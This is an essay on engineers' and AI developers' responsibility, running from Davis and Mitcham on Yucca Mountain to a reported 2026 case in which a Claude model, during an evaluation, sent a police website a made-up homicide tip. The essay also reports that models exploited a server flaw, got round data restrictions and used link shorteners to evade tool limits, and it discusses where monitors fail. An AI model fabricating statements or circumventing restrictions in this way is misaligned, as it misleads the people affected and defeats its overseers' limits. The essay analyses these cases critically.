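Mitcham finds one such rule in Davis's article on planning. Davis defines engineering as a discipline that teachers have passed on to students since it began in the French army in the late seventeenth century. He thinks engineers succeed so often because they move forward in small steps, record what they do, and keep inspecting and repairing what they have built. For example, the Brooklyn Bridge has lasted because workers clean and paint its cables every few years, and because its lanes, first laid out for carriages and trains, were later adapted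 for cars. Its designers were in effect relying on later engineers to look after it. Davis argues that nobody can reasonably count on having the right kind of engineers for more than two or three generations, so engineers cannot, as engineers, plan much further ahead than that.

His main example is the Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada, where the US government planned to store 77,000 metric tons of nuclear waste in 40 miles of tunnels. The repository was meant to keep the waste safe for at least 10,000 years, although the waste would stay dangerous for far longer. Davis says that no work of engineering had been in use for even two centuries. The project had cost $9 billion by the time the government abandoned it in 2011, after Congress ended the funding.

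Davis sees two ways to plan for such a period, and thinks neither is engineering. One is to ensure that suitable engineers always exist, which would take a permanently funded school, at least one "professor of repository science", and enough jobs to attract students. The other is to make the repository simple enough to survive the collapse of civilisation, perhaps as rows of holes filled with canisters and covered with earth. That would have more in common with the Great Pyramid than with anything engineers have built. Under codes of ethics, engineers should work only within their competence and warn clients when a project will not succeed, so Davis concludes that they should refuse to work on Yucca Mountain.

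Mitcham hopes that a professional duty to refuse such projects would bring "a small measure of probity" into engineering and make existential risks less likely. But Davis's rule does not fit those risks well. It limits how long a product must work, whereas an existential risk depends on how long the damage lasts, and a bomb can do lasting damage by working once. To cover Ord's risks, the rule would have to forbid making anything whose dangers will outlast the people able to manage them. Davis considers something like this when he asks whether engineers should stop building nuclear power plants until they can dispose of the waste within about three generations, but he leaves the question open.

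The two men also disagree about who counts as an engineer. Mitcham includes geoengineering, engineered pandemics and AI among engineering's dangers. Davis does not regard genetic engineering, geoengineering or software engineering as engineering, because students in those fields learn a different discipline. Under Davis's definition, a rule for engineers would not apply to many of the people working on the technologies that most worry Ord.

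Mitcham adds that engineers who create risks have a duty to ensure that there will be future engineers to reduce those risks. By Davis's reasoning, engineers cannot ensure this, because it takes the kind of social planning that they are not trained to do. They could train their successors and keep good records, but governments and universities would have to do the rest.

### The far future and the waste already here

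Jonas's imperative, that people must protect the conditions for human life indefinitely, conflicts less than it seems to with Davis's view that engineers cannot do this. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, and Davis separates the standards of a profession from those that should guide governments. Jonas also treated ignorance of the future as a reason for restraint. An engineer can decline to create a hazard without planning for the year 12,000, so refusing a new and dangerous project can satisfy both philosophers.

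In a 2020 essay, Mitcham urges philosophers to think about the longer term. He recalls that Francis Bacon, Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx all made large claims about how technology should serve people. In the late twentieth century, philosophical work on technology split into computer ethics, nanoethics and other specialities, each with its own small questions about privacy, safety and the like. Mitcham thinks there were good reasons for this retreat, including the exaggerations of earlier critics, but that small efforts can be less effective than big ones. Meanwhile the problems have grown. His examples include nuclear proliferation, the loss of species and a world "awash in artificial intelligence and big data".

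Midstream modulation, which Mitcham helped to develop, is a small effort by this standard. He admits that his argument lacks nuance and that Marxist revolutions caused enormous suffering. He asks philosophers to face the danger of catastrophe clearly, but does not say which large changes they should support.

Refusal helps much less with a hazard that already exists. The waste intended for Yucca Mountain is still in scattered stores, and Noema's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future* reports that the surrounding communities never agreed to keep it indefinitely. Davis offers an alternative, which Mitcham leaves out. Engineers could design a store to last two or three generations, from which their successors could retrieve the waste once there was a better solution. Craig, an engineering professor who had served on the board that reviewed the project, gave similar advice in 2004. He wrote in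 *At Yucca Mountain, deadlines take precedence over science* that dry casks could hold the waste safely for many decades. He was more hopeful than Davis, since he thought a sound permanent repository was probably achievable if nobody rushed it.

Temporary storage also has a serious weakness. Each store needs a replacement, so the plan depends on an unbroken line of competent engineers, and Davis says nobody can count on that. If the line broke, casks on the surface might well be more dangerous than canisters deep underground. Someone who followed Jonas in giving more weight to the worst forecast could therefore prefer the repository that Davis wants engineers to refuse.

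Davis accepts that society must keep the waste safe for at least 10,000 years. He would leave the distant future to "futurists or other technologists", though he admits that such technologists may not exist yet. But he allows engineers to join a project like Yucca Mountain if they and their employer agree to judge their part by how it performs over two or three generations. The engineers could build the tunnels and casks and state how long they can vouch for them. Geologists could answer for the rock, and a public authority for the waste. This would be co-responsibility with a definite task for each party. The public authority looks like the weak point. In the Noema article, an anthropologist who worked on public engagement in the US Office of Nuclear Energy describes Yucca Mountain as a sign that the country can engineer structures to last hundreds of thousands of years but cannot keep its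 political commitments for a few decades.

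## Applying the idea to AI and its developers

### Mitcham's own work on AI

Mitcham lists AI among engineering's dangers, but his 2024 article on it, written with Tiantian Liu of Fudan University, is about how AI changes science. *Toward Practical Hermeneutics of Fourth Paradigm AI for Science* (Liu and Mitcham 2024) starts from a 2007 talk by the computer scientist Jim Gray. Gray said that science had been experimental, then theoretical, then based on computer simulation, and was now entering a fourth stage, in which scientists see their data only after software has processed it.

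Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. Liu and Mitcham take from the philosopher Joseph Rouse a distinction between two ways of interpreting science. Theoretical hermeneutics treats science as a body of theories, and on that view machine learning is one more instrument, like Galileo's telescope. Practical hermeneutics looks at what researchers do, including their skills, equipment and institutions. Liu and Mitcham prefer the practical approach because AI is changing all of these. For example, scientists now train models on data that strangers collected, although the field has no settled way to judge datasets, as it does for papers. Some laboratories have also begun to automate the design and running of experiments.

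The article's discussion of ethics is mostly about data, including privacy, consent and Indigenous peoples' control over information about them. It mentions responsibility only in passing and does not develop a duty for AI developers. The article also reports a forecast by the mathematician Weinan E, who expects AI-based science to begin with scientists and end with engineers, as scientific problems turn into computational ones. If he is right, Mitcham's older argument implies that those engineers will have more to take into account, though Liu and Mitcham do not make that connection.

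Mitcham's other work on AI from 2024 is about politics. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025), in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, draw on a published conversation they had with him. They attribute to him the view that ethics is not enough to deal with AI and needs politics as well if people are to flourish. They also describe his chapter "Artificial Intelligence Liberalism", in which he argues that AI's political problems are too great for existing theory. In particular, he questions the liberal idea that the freedom of equal individuals comes before everything else.

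René von Schomberg, who had joined Mitcham in proposing co-responsibility in 2000, objected in 2025. He shares the worry that countries may come to depend on AI systems whose workings are secret, and says the European Union's AI Act fails to address it. But he thinks that Mitcham's interest in national sovereignty over technology would lead away from an open economy, and that it sets limits without offering guidance on what people should build. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina reply that a country can pursue political goals through technology without closing itself off.

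They offer Russia's AI Ethics Code as an example of cooperation between government, universities and companies. But they also say that Russian society takes almost no part in decisions about science and technology, so this co-responsibility does not include the public. More usefully, each organisation that signs the code appoints an ethics officer. An officer who cannot stop a project may achieve little, but many AI developers have had nobody to consult about ethics.

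### Forty developers

The clearest use of Mitcham's ideas about engineers in work on AI developers is in a footnote to *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024). Griffin, Green and Welie argue that developers must know a good deal about fairness, responsibility and justice before they can build systems that respect these principles. In the footnote, they compare this with Mitcham's 2009 argument that engineers lack special knowledge of safety, health and welfare, and add that AI developers likewise receive little or no training in the principles they are expected to put into code.

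AI developers differ from the engineers Mitcham criticises in one way. His complaint is about a promise, since engineers' own codes commit them to protecting the public. Griffin and colleagues say that AI developers are not yet an organised profession, and that most of the pressure on them to build fair systems comes from outside. A developer who has made no such promise isn't breaking one, but the lack of knowledge still matters, because a person unfairly refused a loan by a bank's model is just as badly off either way.

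Griffin interviewed 40 developers from around the world between February and October 2022. Most could describe at least one ethical debate in their field in some detail, usually about biased data. Twenty-seven said that in the previous five years they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do with a dataset or a model. Ten said they had not, and Griffin did not ask the other three. She then asked where they had gone for help, or where they would go if they were ever unsure.

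| Where developers went or would go for help | Number |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or team members | 15 |
| A manager, or further up the company | 11 |
| Nowhere | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Experts inside or outside the company | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| The community the system affects | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

Most people gave more than one answer, and some were describing an imaginary problem, so the numbers do not measure what developers did. Even so, it is striking that only one person mentioned the affected community. If developers do not know what people's welfare requires, an obvious step is to ask those people. Colleagues are easier to reach, but they have usually had the same training. Eleven developers had received no ethics training, and only one had taken a university course devoted to ethics. All 38 who answered the question thought developers should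 have some ethics training.

Training would not have solved every problem they described. One developer built a model for a bank that gave credit cards to people with no credit history. The model had only demographic data, and it lent much less to women than to men. The developer noticed this and told a manager, who answered, "it is what it is". This developer had ethical sensitivity but not the power to change the decision. Four of the 40 described knowing what was right and being unable to do it, and three of those left their team or company. If responsibility depends on power, the manager was more responsible than the developer.

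Another developer asked whether the responsibility of people in the field ends when a system works properly or also covers its effects. The example was a platform that spreads false information while functioning as its builders intended. Under Mitcham's duty to take more into account, responsibility clearly covers the effects. The duty includes no guidance on how a developer with six hours of software problems to fix, as one participant described, will find time to consider them.

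Forty is a small number for a worldwide study. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably think about it more than their colleagues, so the real situation may have been worse. The interviews ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of how developers deal with today's AI agents, which can carry out tasks on live websites without a person approving each step.

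### The responsibility gap

Such agents make the problem of responsibility gaps more pressing. A responsibility gap is a supposed case in which an AI system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the problem in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can control it and predict its behaviour. The makers of a machine that learns may be unable to do either. It then seems unfair to blame them, and there seems to be no point in blaming the machine instead.

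A developer who worked entirely alone could still face such a gap, so it is different from the problem of many hands.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap does not exist, because people hold one another responsible in several ways, and not all of them require control over the exact outcome. An everyday example supports him. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. His argument is convincing when a person took an obvious risk, but weaker when developers took every reasonable precaution and the system still did something nobody had imagined. Those developers may owe the victim an explanation and some help, but it would be harsh to blame them.

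Another reply is to fill the gap by agreement. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about military robots, proposed that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what the machines do. Victims would then know whom to hold to account. But an organisation could choose someone to take the blame who had no say in the project. Mitcham's principle that responsibility follows power suggests accepting such a promise only from a person who can stop the system from being used. Neither this proposal nor Tigard's reply depends on Mitcham, so they are parallels to his argument and not applications of it.

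Griffin and colleagues expect legal liability to continue to fall on the institutions that use AI systems, and they think this is right. They add that the difficulty of finding a single morally responsible developer is no reason to leave developers out of the discussion. Their point is sensible because a company can pay damages for a harm without anyone there learning how to prevent the next one.

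Jonas instead asks what people must do before any harm occurs. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, who cite both Jonas and Mitcham, say that Jonas inspired the best-known definition of responsible innovation, as care for the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation". For AI, this means developers should anticipate effects, involve other people, question their own assumptions and change course when they learn something new. Developers would still have these duties if there were a responsibility gap, since none of them requires an accurate prediction. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina doubt that the approach can succeed while the companies that develop technology depend on growth. Their objection is serious, and several of Griffin's developers made the same complaint about incentives.

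Extending Jonas's ethics to AI does not obviously create duties to the machines. Jonas argued against the cybernetics of his day that a machine can serve a purpose without having a purpose of its own. In his theory, living things have a claim on people because they strive to stay alive. An AI system that pursues a goal through many steps looks more like an organism than a thermostat does. A follower of Jonas would still ask whether anything is good or bad for the system. Until there is reason to think something is, the duty is to the people the system affects.

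### A false tip to the police

An incident in Philadelphia in July 2026 is used here only to illustrate Mitcham's argument, and the reports of it do not mention him.

The AI company Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote as a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The website had not described anyone.

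The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

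Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

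The developers had thought about the risks of using real websites, and their instructions barred the model from buying anything, giving out personal data, opening or logging in to accounts, and sending anything "destructive". But as Anthropic acknowledged in the passage Bot Mutiny quotes, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". For the purposes of the test, a webpage was material for a practice task and a form was a set of boxes to fill in. This picture left out the person who would read what the model wrote. Mitcham's argument about models would lead one to expect this, because the detective and the victim's family still exist even if the task description does not include them.

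The word "destructive" may have added to the problem. A false tip does not delete or break anything, so the rule did not clearly cover it, even though the tip could have wasted investigators' time or given a family false hope.

The developers could have foreseen that the model would submit a real form, even though nobody could have predicted that it would reach this page and write this message. Many webpages have forms, and a model that invents tasks on random pages will sooner or later complete one. Some of those forms will go to a hospital, a court or the police. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the list of forbidden actions may have looked thorough when someone wrote it. But the developers could have seen the risk without imagining a murder inquiry, just by asking what happens when the model presses "submit".

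The way the developers wrote the rules also mattered. For a test on strangers' websites, a list of what a model may do, such as reading pages and following links, is safer than a list of what it may not do, because any action the developers forget to list is forbidden rather than allowed.

The duty fell most obviously on whoever wrote the instructions, but others shared it because they could have prevented the tip or found it sooner. If one team wrote the instructions, another gave the model access to the web, and a third checked the logs, each might reasonably have assumed that the others had considered the people behind the websites. The company's managers could have prevented this by making it somebody's job to consider those people. The police were much less responsible, because they had no reason to expect tips from a language model and the website's spam marking worked.

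Governments and the public could do little about the incident until they knew of it. Fortune reports that Anthropic notified each agency involved in its cases and briefed the White House on them. Companies must disclose risks recorded only in their own logs before citizens and lawmakers can share responsibility for them.

A foreseeable kind of mistake led to this case, so a responsibility gap isn't needed to explain it. The link-shortening cases are better candidates for such a gap, because the models got around a limit Anthropic had set in a way that Anthropic's developers may not have considered. Even there, the gap would be temporary, because once a company has seen a model do this, it can expect other models to try it.

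Strict liability would have achieved very little in Philadelphia, because nobody suffered a loss that a court could measure. If the developers failed in a duty, it was the duty to look ahead.

### When developers cannot predict what they have made

Engineers can usually rely on materials such as steel to behave the same way tomorrow as today. Developers train a large AI model without specifying everything it will do, and they often cannot predict how it will respond to text it has not seen before. An engineer's calculations leave out part of the world in which people will use the product, but AI developers also lack knowledge of much of the product itself.

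Jonas and Mitcham both make responsibility depend on knowledge as well as power. AI developers know less about what they have made than engineers do, which is a good reason to blame them less for a particular surprise. But their ignorance does not reduce their duty to investigate. If it did, a company could lessen its responsibility by studying its models less, which would be absurd. Developers who know that they cannot predict a system already have a reason to limit what it can do. Jonas made this point by treating the admission of ignorance as part of the duty.

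Unpredictability strengthens the case for testing, because developers cannot calculate what a trained system will do. But the Philadelphia tip came from a test in which Anthropic's developers tried out a model on the websites of people who had not agreed to take part. More testing of that kind would have exposed more strangers to the same risk, so the duty to take more into account must cover tests as well as the finished product.

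Developers can make such tests safer without predicting what the model will do. They can test it on copies of websites, or put a filter between the model and the internet that stops it from sending forms. But a copied website may not behave like the real one, and a simple filter would also block harmless forms, such as some search boxes. A model that behaves well under these conditions may still misbehave outside them. The loss of realism seems well worth accepting to keep a model from sending forms to a police tip line.

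Deciding how much restraint to ask for is harder when the possible harm is greater. A false tip can be withdrawn, and developers can learn from it, but a model that runs commands on other people's servers could do damage that nobody can undo, and then learning from the first accident is not good enough. The argument for restraint comes closest to Jonas's position in such cases. The less developers can predict and repair, the stronger their reasons to withhold an ability from a system until they have evidence that it is safe.

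Anthropic chose restraint after the event, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny. It also said it was changing how it trains its models. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That explanation does not obviously fit the tip, since no rule against forms blocked the model. Training a model to stop at obstacles may not teach it to consider who will read a form.

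Monitoring has a similar weakness if it is designed to detect the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into kinds, that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks these actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person, which is much better than finding them in a log ten weeks later. But the model in Philadelphia was on a website where its developers had sent it, doing the kind of task they had asked for, so there was no escape to detect. A monitor would have had to detect that the form mattered to somebody else.
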